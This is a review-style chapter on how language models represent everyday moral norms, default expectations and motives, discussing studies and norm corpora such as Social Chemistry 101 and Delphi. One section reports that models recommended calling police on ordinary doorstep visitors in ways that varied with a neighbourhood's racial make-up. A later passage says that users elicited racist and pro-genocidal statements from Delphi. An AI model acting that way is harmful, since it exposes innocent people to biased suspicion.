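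A model might also confuse moral badness with other kinds of badness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had models rate sentences for morality and grammar, and estimate the price of an object in the background. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its price estimates followed the morality of the scene more closely than the actual price. Large closed models mostly avoided the confusion about grammar. The kinds of value already overlapped internally in the three base models the researchers examined, so the overlap doesn't require post-training.

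Morality distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and low prices had almost no effect on their moral ratings, which correlated with people's at between 0.91 and 0.99. Confusing moral good with other kinds of good is therefore a poor explanation for models' errors in how severely they judge wrongs.

Cho and colleagues also tested the effect of text frequency more directly, by measuring how improbable each sentence was under Qwen2.5 7B and comparing this with the model's moral ratings. The correlation was weak (−0.15) and, with 68 sentences, could be due to chance. So this model, at least, doesn't seem to rate an act as worse simply because the sentence describing it is unusual. But the test only covers how rare particular wordings are, and a model could pass it while still having learned what "assault" means mostly from descriptions of the worst assaults.

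## Default expectations: what a model assumes when nothing is said

If a story mentions that a treasurer took the club's cash box home on Friday evening, most readers assume she will bring it back with the money still in it, even though the story doesn't state this. This is a default expectation, an assumption that a reader or model makes about an act, motive or outcome when the text doesn't specify it.

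A default expectation differs from a frequency estimate. Someone who thinks that one treasurer in 200 steals will assume that a given treasurer is honest, and would still assume so if they thought the figure was one in 20. A corpus could therefore make a model overestimate theft tenfold without changing what it assumes about a given treasurer. That assumption would reverse only if theft came to seem more likely than honesty. Similarly, a reader who concluded from text that people break nine promises in ten might expect a given promise to be broken.

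When an account doesn't mention a wrong, that is evidence that the wrong didn't happen. Suppose one in ten treasurers who take the cash box home for the weekend steals from it, and writers mention nine in ten of these thefts. Of 1,000 accounts, 900 concern honest treasurers and 100 concern thieves, but only 10 of those 100 leave out the theft. If a finished account doesn't mention a theft, the chance that there was one is 10 in 910, or about 1%. The more reliably writers report wrongs, the safer it is to assume that an unmentioned wrong didn't happen. This inference is weaker for an unfinished story, because a writer who opens with a cash box may be about to describe a theft.

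A default expectation is an assumption about the facts, not a moral verdict. Two readers who agree on how wrong theft is will still judge a treasurer differently if one suspects her of stealing and the other doesn't.

### What people take to be normal

People's own defaults seem to mix descriptive and injunctive norms. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches daily. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and a third gave a "normal" amount.

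| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Students who cheat in an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Bullied pupils in a middle school | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 605 | 136 | 637 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the amount people called normal fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. By chance, about a third of the quantities would do so. The amount of lying people called normal, for example, was well below what they thought was usual. But the pattern didn't hold for every wrong, since the normal amount of bullying was almost the same as the average and the normal amount of tax cheating was slightly above it. Bear and Knobe also chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the proportion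 may not hold for other quantities.

Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" to study how people learn what is normal. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. When some participants then had to draw a normal stagnar, both the average length and the best-graded length influenced their drawings. Others had to draw an average stagnar, and the best-graded length did not influence theirs, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average. The average and best-graded lengths together explained only about 15% of the variation in the drawings.

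Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people who had to answer quickly tended to treat immoral acts as impossible. People know on reflection that others steal, so these answers show what they leave out of consideration before they reflect.

These findings complicate the prediction for language models. People eagerly report wrongs, but they also seem to assume decency when no wrong is mentioned. A model that imitates their writing could pick up both habits.

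### Do language models lean towards the ideal?

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) adapted these experiments for GPT-4. They asked it for the average and ideal values of 40 quantities, many of them the same as Bear and Knobe's, and separately for the first number that came to mind. They repeated each question ten times and got usable answers for 36 quantities. In 24 of these, the first number was on the ideal side of the average, more than expected by chance. They also reprinted people's answers to similar questions from an earlier study.

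| Quantity | People's average | People's first number | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told in a week | 9.57 | 8.44 | 8.46 | 3.50 |
| Students who cheat in an exam | 33.0% | 19.5% | 67.3% | 3.35% |
| People who lie on a dating website | 50.6% | 47.2% | 55.1% | 3.27% |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 437 | 350 | 508 | 2.88 |
| Calories eaten in a day | 2,226 | 1,859 | 2,400 | 3.70 |

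GPT-4's first numbers can be explained more simply by a tendency to name small numbers than by a pull towards the ideal. For most quantities, GPT-4 named a number near 3, whether the unit was lies, dollars or calories. With randomness set to zero, every first number was between 2 and 4. The ideal amount of most of these things is below the average, so a small number usually counts as a shift towards the ideal. A program that always answered 3 would have scored 26 out of 36, two more than GPT-4.

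Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow instructions, may be especially prone to this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem in its title to that training. A model may be able to describe how a quantity varies but fail to produce that variation when asked for one value at a time.

GPT-4's averages are more informative than its first numbers, and they don't consistently exaggerate wrongdoing. GPT-4 estimated twice as much exam cheating as people did, but it estimated that 1.4% of a city's people drive drunk, while people estimated 11.3%. The human averages are also guesses, and they are unstable. The average of 9.57 lies a week in this table is much lower than the 24.25 that Bear and Knobe's participants gave, and close to what those participants called normal.

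A second experiment avoids the problem with the number 3. Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about an invented hobby, "glubbing", and listed the weekly hours of 100 people, centred on 45. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and longer hours had better grades. In the other, glubbing carried health risks and shorter hours had better grades. GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. Its estimates of the average stayed close to the true value in both versions. Random grades produced no significant shift.

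The glubbing result is good evidence that GPT-4 could mix an ideal into what looks like a neutral guess. However, the prompt spelled the ideal out, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4 does the same with ideals it picked up in training. A third experiment, which used ready-made descriptions of people and things, comes closer to testing this. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how prototypical each of 46 descriptions was, such as one of a grandmother or a schoolteacher. In 39 cases, the prototypicality rating was on the ideal side of the averageness rating. But one of the three questions behind the prototypicality score asked whether the description was a "good example", which invites a judgment of quality.

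*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) summarises an expanded version with 500 quantities and 15 models, and reports that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and with post-training. This is relevant to where defaults come from, but the researchers say they have separated the possible sources of the ideals "only coarsely". If post-training also makes single answers less varied, some of the growth could come from that rather than from stronger ideals.

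### Suspicion: when to call the police

Home-camera footage is useful for studying the opposite error, since the person at the door is usually a stranger and the video doesn't show why they came. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring cameras had shared on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Human annotators classified 365 (39%) as thefts or break-ins. The rest showed people waiting at an entrance, leaving it or talking to a resident.

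The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video, described the subject as an unfamiliar person near someone's home, and asked either whether a crime was happening or whether to call the police. Each model answered each question three times per video, giving 2,784 responses.

| Model | Crime: yes | Crime: no | Crime: unclear or refused | Police: yes | Police: no | Police: unclear or refused |
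|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 1,992 | 782 | 109 | 429 | 2,246 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 |

All three models sometimes recommended calling the police about a video in which they had said no crime was happening. In one such video, annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. When asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 described a person standing near the door and looking at some papers. When asked whether to call the police, it said yes, because the person seemed to be lingering suspiciously over someone else's mail and it was "better to be cautious".

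Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, but caution could produce much of it. Someone who thinks missing a burglary is ten times as bad as making a needless call should call the police whenever the chance of a burglary is above 1 in 11. If the chance is 1 in 5, that person could say without contradiction that there is probably no crime and that somebody should call the police. We can infer from the second answer how they weigh the two mistakes, but very little about what they expect of strangers.

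Caution alone doesn't explain why the facts changed between GPT-4's two answers, from a person reading papers to a person going through another household's mail. The word "police" may have been enough to prompt a more sinister reading, because crime words tend to occur together in text. The recommendations also varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, although the prompts never mentioned the neighbourhood. Equal caution towards everyone would not produce that difference.

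The question closest to a default expectation was whether a crime was happening. Annotators found a crime in 39% of the videos, but GPT-4 reported one in only 10 of its 2,002 clear answers, and Gemini in none. The models more likely failed to detect crimes than assumed that people were innocent, since a theft can be hard to spot in ten still frames.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are no guide to how a current assistant would treat a visitor. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a broad range of later work and concludes that language models still apply social norms inconsistently. This doesn't show that they lean towards suspicion, since a model can be inconsistent without doing so.

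### Charity: why someone reports a colleague

The more recent *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found an error in the opposite direction. It compared a model's explanations with those of 201 people from an earlier study by Brotzeller and others. The participants had read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it within the company, to the regulator or to a newspaper. The participants then wrote why they thought he had acted that way.

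Wu and Shi gave the same story to the post-trained Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". They collected 100 completions for each version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people. Its sorting of the human answers closely matched the original researchers'.

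Across the four versions, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0 to 1% of the model's completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, it was 0 to 7%. The model could evidently produce a malicious motive, but almost never did until the story gave a reason for one.

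The comparison exaggerates the gap if the model's answers are less varied than people's. Fifty people give 50 points of view, but one post-trained model asked 100 times may give the most common view nearly every time, so that a motive named by one person in ten disappears. This could explain why 100% of the model's completions named self-interest when Stephan kept quiet, compared with 81% of people. It doesn't explain why 35% of the completions named duty when he reported the problem within the company or to the regulator, compared with over 70% of people. For reports within the company, 87% of the completions instead named concern for others, compared with 49% of people.

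This objection applies less to the ratings, because Wu and Shi calculated them from the probabilities the model gave every point on the scale. In a second story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. People and models rated 12 statements about his motives from 1 to 6. Gemma's ratings of his intent to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's, depending on what he did. When he reported the fraud, Gemma also rated him as less self-interested and more concerned for others than people did. When he kept quiet, it rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others, so its ratings were not always more favourable to him.

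The pattern also appears in much stronger models. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor who reported the fraud 0.08 to 1.71 points less malicious than people did, and 0.59 to 1.59 points more concerned for others.

Calling this charity an error assumes that people are right. Stephan and Dr Bauer are fictional, so there is no fact about what they wanted, and the original stories give neither of them a reason for malice. People may be too quick to see spite in someone who reports a colleague. The study does establish that a researcher who used these models as substitutes for human participants would get kinder answers than people give.

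### Internal readings and stated ratings

An assistant might rate malice low because nothing in its internal state indicates malice. Or its internal state might indicate malice but have little effect on the answer, for instance because post-training discouraged unkind remarks about people who report fraud. Ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so Wu and Shi compared the ratings with what they could read from Gemma's internal state.

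They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that each estimate one property from the numbers that make up a model's internal state. To train the probes, they described 70 everyday events in four versions each, changing only the sentence that gave the person's motive: duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. They then applied each probe to Gemma's internal state just before it gave its rating for Dr Bauer. At the same point, they calculated the stated rating as the average of the numbers 1 to 6, weighted by the probability Gemma gave each.

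Both measurements use the same scale, where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive and 0 to texts that state its opposite. The opposite of duty is intent to harm, and the opposite of concern for others is self-interest. A rating well below the internal reading would suggest that Gemma's rating understates the motive it represents internally, and one well above would suggest that it overstates it. The table gives the results for the version in which Dr Bauer goes to the authorities.

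| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of the two good motives were far above the internal readings. It rated the doctor's duty even higher than the duty of people in texts that state it outright. For the two bad motives, the differences between ratings and readings were small enough to be due to chance. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is missing from the internal readings as well as the ratings, and that Gemma adds the extra virtue when it answers.

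The probe detects malice when the story contains it. When the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only implied a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The rating for intent to harm was 0.15 below the internal reading, so the test can't rule out that Gemma's ratings modestly understate the malice it represents internally.

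Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal state directly. Just before the answer, they added 88% of the average difference between the texts about malice and the texts about duty. Gemma's ratings of intent to harm then matched people's on average, and its ratings of self-interest nearly did. This supports the idea that the answer depends on what the probe measures. However, Gemma's ratings of concern for others, which were already too high, rose further.

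A low internal reading means only that the probe doesn't detect the malice along the one direction it uses. Gemma could hold relevant information in some other form. The Claude models' internal states aren't public, so no one outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement on them, and it's unknown whether their similar ratings arise in the same way.

### Does text full of wrongs make models suspicious?

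Models found much less malice in Stephan than people do. They would probably have found at least as much if a corpus full of wrongs made models expect wrongdoing in general. But whistleblowers are an awkward test, because the wrongdoer in a story about fraud is someone else. News reports and films tend to treat the person who exposes a fraud sympathetically, so a model could have learned to expect both fraud from companies and good motives from those who report it. The treasurer with the cash box would be a better test, since nothing in her story suggests that she is either a hero or a thief.

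A model that has learned writers' habits well should show this jump after the grudge sentence. Writers seldom mention a grudge unless it matters to the story, and they seldom leave out a malicious motive if the story depends on it. A model trained on such text should therefore assume little malice when a story gives no hint of it and a great deal when there is one. No people answered the version with the grudge, so it's unclear whether 55 to 93% is an overreaction. If people would have named malice in 40% of their answers, the model would assume too little malice without a hint and too much with one, and an average over both kinds of story would hide the two errors.

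Post-training could also explain the charitable defaults. Song and colleagues attribute biases in language models to the pre-training data, the network design, and training on the preferences of biased human raters. Most of the studies of defaults described here tested only finished assistants, in which all three sources are mixed together. The mixed results of *OptimismBench* also make it hard to predict the direction of any effect from post-training.

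Wu and Shi tried to separate the stages by running the base version of Gemma on the same stories. Comparing the ratings didn't work because the base model hardly used the scale. Its ratings for texts stating opposite motives differed by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for the post-trained version. The internal readings were more helpful. They indicated no more malice in the base model than in the post-trained one, which counts against the idea that post-training only hid the base model's suspicion behind charitable answers.

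This evidence is weak because it comes from only two layers of one small model. The prompts also differed, because Wu and Shi had to show the base model four examples to get it to give ratings. One example gave a low rating to a statement attributing an annoying motive to a neighbour, which may have made the model's own ratings more charitable.

Researchers could avoid the problem with the scale by using the sentence about Stephan, because a base model can complete "because he wanted to" without examples or numbers. They could collect several hundred completions from both versions of Gemma, for Stephan and for characters such as the treasurer. If malice appeared much more often in the base model's completions than in the post-trained model's, that would suggest the charity comes from post-training. If malice were rare in both, the charity would more probably come from the text.

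## Norm corpora: moral rules written down on purpose

Researchers can collect norms that usually go unstated by paying people to write them down. A norm corpus is a dataset of norms, or of judgments of particular acts, that people deliberately wrote or labelled. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 292,000 short rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They call each one a rule of thumb, which joins a judgment ("it is rude") to an act ("to run a blender at 5am"). Later collections borrow heavily from this one, so its strengths and gaps have spread to them.

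### From a forum post to a rule

Forbes and colleagues started with 104,000 situations, each a single sentence. In one, someone wants to uninvite a friend or ex-friend from their wedding for bad-mouthing the marriage. The sentence is the title of a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a section of the forum Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote on the answer, but the dataset omits their verdicts.

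Online workers marked the people mentioned in each sentence so that later labels could refer to them. For each situation, a worker then wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind. The published rules for the wedding are that people who pay for a celebration may invite whoever they want, that it is reasonable to uninvite a former friend, and that telling invited guests they can't come is tacky.

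The instructions told workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour, as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it. It also had to be relevant to the situation, and the instructions give "it is rude to point at strangers" as an example of an irrelevant rule for a wedding dispute. Workers could not restate a rule in reverse, for example by writing that it is irresponsible to avoid one's chores and then that it is responsible to do them.

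Finally, workers separated the act in each rule from the judgment and answered questions about both. The table shows five of the twelve labels for the rule about telling invited guests they can't come. The answers in the last column are illustrations based on the label definitions.

| Label | What the worker answers | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | How good or bad the act is according to the rule, from "very bad" to "very good" | Bad |
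| Agreement | How many people probably agree with the rule: under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% or over 90% | 75–90% |
| Cultural pressure | How strongly people around the worker encourage or discourage the act | Pressure against |
| Legality | Whether the act is legal, illegal, or illegal but often tolerated | Legal |
| Taking action | Whether the person in the situation does the act | No evidence either way |

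### What the procedure corrects

The instruction about the five-year-old makes obvious rules worth stating. For the situation "Punching someone", Forbes and colleagues give the rule that it is unacceptable to injure a person, which hardly anyone would write to a friend.

Asking for general rules also produces norms that apply beyond the breach that prompted them. The wedding post is about one withdrawn invitation, but the rule also covers the many hosts who stand by their invitations and never post about it. The judgment scale includes such conduct too, with a middle option for acts that are normal or generally expected. The example given is turning up to work on time.

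The agreement label separates disputed norms from settled ones, which addresses the excess of controversy in text. The instructions give "It's okay to have an abortion" as the example of 50% agreement and a rule against deliberately hurting one's pets as the example of over 90%.

The labels are much less helpful on severity. The examples of a "very bad" act are slashing tyres and destroying someone's phone, so murder can only get the same label as vandalism. The legality labels don't separate murder from lesser crimes either, because theft and murder are both examples of "illegal". A model trained on these labels alone could learn that murder and vandalism are both seriously wrong, but not that murder is far worse.

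Workers can also miss an obvious norm when the situation draws attention to something else. None of the three published wedding rules prohibits bad-mouthing a friend's marriage, although that started the dispute. All three concern whether a host may withdraw an invitation, which is the question the author asked. Other situations get fuller coverage, such as "Punching a friend who stole from me", whose rules deal with the punch, the theft, the betrayal and the wish for revenge.

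Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, found a related gap when they used the rules to explain verdicts on r/AmITheAsshole. Many situations had only a few rules, which in most cases all supported the same side. They filled the gap by reversing judgments, for instance replacing "It is okay" with "It is not okay". This produces an opposing verdict on the same act but can't supply a norm that no worker thought of.

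### The occasions are still troubles

The rules in Social Chemistry 101 are new, but the situations come from existing text.

| Source | Situations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit section for personal confessions | 32,000 | 31% | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| r/AmITheAsshole | 30,000 | 29% | "not wanting to do household chores" |
| Dear Abby, a newspaper advice column | 12,000 | 12% | "Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House" |
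| ROCStories, short stories about everyday life | 30,000 | 29% | "Clark Ryder was proud of his job as a photojournalist." |

About 71% of the situations therefore come from places where people write about their problems. People rarely write to Dear Abby about ordinary good conduct, such as a neighbour returning a ladder on time. The remaining 29% are more ordinary, but they are sentences from stories, and even a five-sentence story usually needs something to happen.

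This selection affects which norms get written down and in what form, though a rule can still be accurate even if a quarrel prompted it. If the trouble is an unemptied bin, a worker will probably write that avoiding chores is irresponsible, and the ban on inverting rules then stops them from adding the positive version. The corpus may therefore contain more about neglecting chores than about doing them, much like the text it was meant to supplement.

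Forbes and colleagues describe the ROCStories situations as generally less controversial, but they don't report how the judgments differ by source. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reuses 400 of the rules and illustrates each source with three of them. Among these and the examples that Forbes and colleagues print to illustrate the sources, four of the seven rules from r/confessions condemn something, compared with one of the eight from ROCStories. Fifteen examples are far too few to establish a difference, but the dataset records both the source and the judgment, so a simple count would show whether there is one.

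### Agreement is not obedience

The agreement label does not show how often people obey a norm. A rule with over 90% agreement may not be one that over 90% of people follow, so a developer can't use the label to correct a model's estimate of how common wrongdoing is.

A label for agreement with a rule can't show how often people follow it, because people break rules they agree with, as the visitors who littered in Cialdini's car park presumably did. The gap between agreement and obedience must also vary between norms, because most people agree with the rules against lying and murder, but lying is common and murder is extremely rare.

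None of the other labels measures obedience either, since none records how many people do the act. For the cultural pressure label, Forbes and colleagues asked workers how much a culture encourages or frowns on an act. They write that this label corresponds to descriptive norms, but the question is about approval, which makes it an injunctive norm in Cialdini's terms.

Even as a measure of agreement, the label is usually a single worker's guess about other people's opinions. For each of the 400 rules that Galarnyk and colleagues reuse, 50 workers made this guess. Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement among these workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got −0.032. With alpha this low, one worker's label is poor evidence that one rule is more widely accepted than another. The workers may still have broadly agreed,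 because alpha can be close to zero when most answers fall into the same one or two options, as they would if nearly everyone accepts most of the rules.

The label for whether someone in the situation does the act may be more useful for studying frequency. Researchers could combine it with the judgment label to find what share of the acts in each source are good or bad. That share would describe what people choose to post about, not how they behave, but researchers who also knew how often people did the same acts could use it to estimate reporting rates. To measure obedience directly, researchers would have to ask a different question, such as how many of 100 people in the situation would do the act, and compare the answers with observed behaviour.

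### Real disputes with verdicts

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) designed another norm corpus, *Scruples*, partly because of reporting bias. They cite Gordon and Van Durme's paper and argue that fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people encounter. They therefore collected 32,766 complete posts from r/AmITheAsshole, in which people describe something they did or are thinking of doing, and 626,714 verdicts from other users. In one post, a user describes shutting the door on a salesperson before he could speak, which a friend thought was rude. All seven verdicts blamed the salesperson.

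Real anecdotes avoid the murders and betrayals that novelists invent, but the forum's posts are also a selective sample. In a sample of them, 89% of verdicts found a transgression: 54.4% blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the post's author and 4.8% blamed everyone. Only 8.9% found that nobody was in the wrong, and the rest asked for more information. These figures don't show how often ordinary encounters involve a transgression, because people post only when they suspect that somebody has behaved badly.

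The forum also attracts people who are unsure whether they did wrong. Someone who has robbed a bank or kept a promise has no reason to ask, so an advice forum over-reports borderline cases, whereas news over-reports the gravest wrongs. *Scruples* is therefore a good source for the small rules of daily life that laws and scriptures leave out, but a poor one for norms that nobody disputes.

A second part of the dataset deals with severity. Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of acts from the posts, paired them at random and had five workers choose the less ethical act in each of 10,000 pairs. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Comparing acts in pairs avoids using a scale that gives murder and vandalism the same label. However, each act appears in at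 most two pairs, which is too few to rank all the acts, and the choices don't show how much worse one act is than the other.

### Pairing good conduct with bad

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains equal numbers of moral and immoral actions by design. Each of its 12,000 stories has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, the main character's goal, a moral way of achieving it and the consequence, and an immoral way of achieving it and the consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. He walks her on a lead for an hour in the moral version and lets her run loose in the immoral one.

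For every breach, the corpus also describes someone keeping the norm in the same circumstances, the kind of uneventful good conduct that ordinary text leaves out. The workers had to describe the acts without loaded words such as "steal" and "assaulted", so a model can't simply learn to react to the vocabulary of crime. The equal numbers of good and bad acts correct the shortage of good examples, but they are artificial, and a model that treated them as real frequencies would learn that people break norms half the time.

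The consequences introduce a new distortion, because in most of the stories moral acts end well and immoral acts end badly. When James keeps his dog on the lead, she comes home exhausted from her walk, but when he lets her off it, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. Emelin and colleagues found that a model could tell moral from immoral acts with 98 to 99% accuracy from the consequences alone. They suggest that the pattern is mostly true to life, but many wrongs go unnoticed, and most walks without a lead probably end without incident. A model trained on these stories could wrongly learn to expect that wrongdoing always turns out badly, even if every moral judgment in the corpus were correct.

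*Moral Stories* takes its norms from Social Chemistry 101, leaving out those that were controversial or morally neutral. ETHICS also covers uncontroversial cases, but with its own scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) created it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, mainly to test what models know. One part consists of common-sense moral judgments, including short everyday scenarios with clear answers, which people rarely bring to an advice forum. The other parts cover justice, duties, virtues and well-being. Such a test can reveal that a model lacks an obvious norm only if its authors thought to include that norm.

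### Norms tied to settings

For Social Chemistry 101, workers start with a situation and write the norms that apply to it. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse this order in *NormBank*. They give workers a setting and a behaviour, such as drinking coffee in a café, and ask in what circumstances the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee is expected of a customer but not of a barista at work. *NormBank* contains 155,000 norms, each tied to details such as the person's role, age or country. This design depends far less on trouble than the others do, because workers can write about a behaviour even when no one has done anything wrong.

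Some reporting bias can still enter through the choice of settings and behaviours. Many of the settings came from a collection of film scenes, and GPT-3 proposed the roles and behaviours. GPT-3 had learned from text how people behave, so it would be more likely to propose behaviour that people write about. Ziems and colleagues also prompted it for unexpected behaviour, which widens the range but probably adds more breaches of norms than ordinary routines.

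NormBank comes closer than the other corpora to recording how common a behaviour is, but it mixes frequency with obligation. Its "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what people very probably do, while "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is very rare. A dentist who spits on the floor and a dentist who wears a bow tie could both be labelled "unexpected", although only the spitting is wrong. Asking about obligation and frequency separately would have made the dataset much more useful for checking a model's estimates of how common behaviours are.

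Quality is another limitation. Other workers judged that about 73% of the entries they checked expressed a norm, and that only around half were fully correct. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in knowledge. One worker marked honouring ancestors as normal for Cambodians at their New Year, while another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

### Delphi: a model trained on norms

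Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, shows what a model can learn from these collections. Users type in an act or a question, and it returns a short moral judgment. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public demonstration received more than four million queries.

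Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from *Moral Stories*, 28,000 from a dataset about offensive posts and 21,000 from ETHICS. Since *Moral Stories* also took its norms from Social Chemistry, roughly 97% of the Norm Bank goes back to that one collection and its four sources. The Norm Bank also has far fewer than 1.7 million separate norms, because Delphi's developers rewrote the same material in several forms. For instance, they turned a rule that it is kind to protect people's feelings into the claim that doing so is rude, which Delphi had to reject.

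*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares Delphi with general language models on examples held back from training.

| Model | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

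In both papers, Jiang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3's score rose by more than 22 points when the prompt included some examples. A few examples can't teach the norms of daily life, so they must mainly have shown GPT-3 what kind of answer the test required. The comparison also favours Delphi, because the test questions come from the same collections as its training data and follow the same patterns of wording and judgment.

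Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, about 1,700 judgments, and 93.2% with all 1.7 million. The remaining examples added about six points, a modest gain, so most of what Delphi needed must already have been in the model. This also supports the view that models can pick up unstated norms from indirect evidence in text. Some of that knowledge may not have come from ordinary text, however, because Delphi was built on a model already trained on sets of common-sense questions, some of them about social situations.

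### What the Norm Bank still leaves out

Soon after the release, visitors got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts. Delphi's answers were also favourable to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and became unfavourable only at $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept conditions.

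The answers about genocide are the most revealing, because few norms have wider support than the one against it. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the kinds of query that the Norm Bank under-represents. This gap is expected, because the Norm Bank draws on sources such as Reddit and advice columns, where people ask about weddings and household chores, not whether genocide could be justified by its benefits. The corpus was designed to state obvious norms, but it left out one of the most obvious because no situation prompted a worker to write it down.

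Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender or other identities, and had workers correct the answers. In the second, they combined Delphi with ten general moral principles set out by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The second version was 3.7% more accurate on difficult, morally charged queries from the demonstration, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Stating the gravest norms outright thus helped with the cases that the situations had missed.

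Another test suggests that reporting bias can affect which groups a model judges harshly. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of cases. Poor and homeless people were among the groups most affected, but Delphi also made errors about wealthy, beautiful and non-disabled people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention such advantages except to criticise them. A text that calls someone "a wealthy person" is more likely to be about privilege than one that doesn't mention the person's wealth, so the phrase can acquire negative connotations.

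When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Part of the original error may therefore have come from confusing descriptive claims with injunctive ones. Someone who denies that people in North Korea have a certain right might mean only that their government doesn't respect it.

Delphi also made mistakes about default circumstances. Ziems and colleagues point out that it judged breathing heavily and asking someone about their sex life to be inappropriate. Both are acceptable in some settings, for example breathing heavily on a running track or asking about a patient's sex life in a doctor's surgery. They are unremarkable there, so text is more likely to mention them when they are out of place.

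### Description or moral advice?

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the Delphi project itself. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a descriptive model, which predicts how people judge acts without deciding what is right. But Talat and colleagues call it "an inconsistent model of normative ethics". They also criticise the Norm Bank as a basis for a model that makes moral judgments, and argue that ethical inquiry is not a test that a machine can pass.

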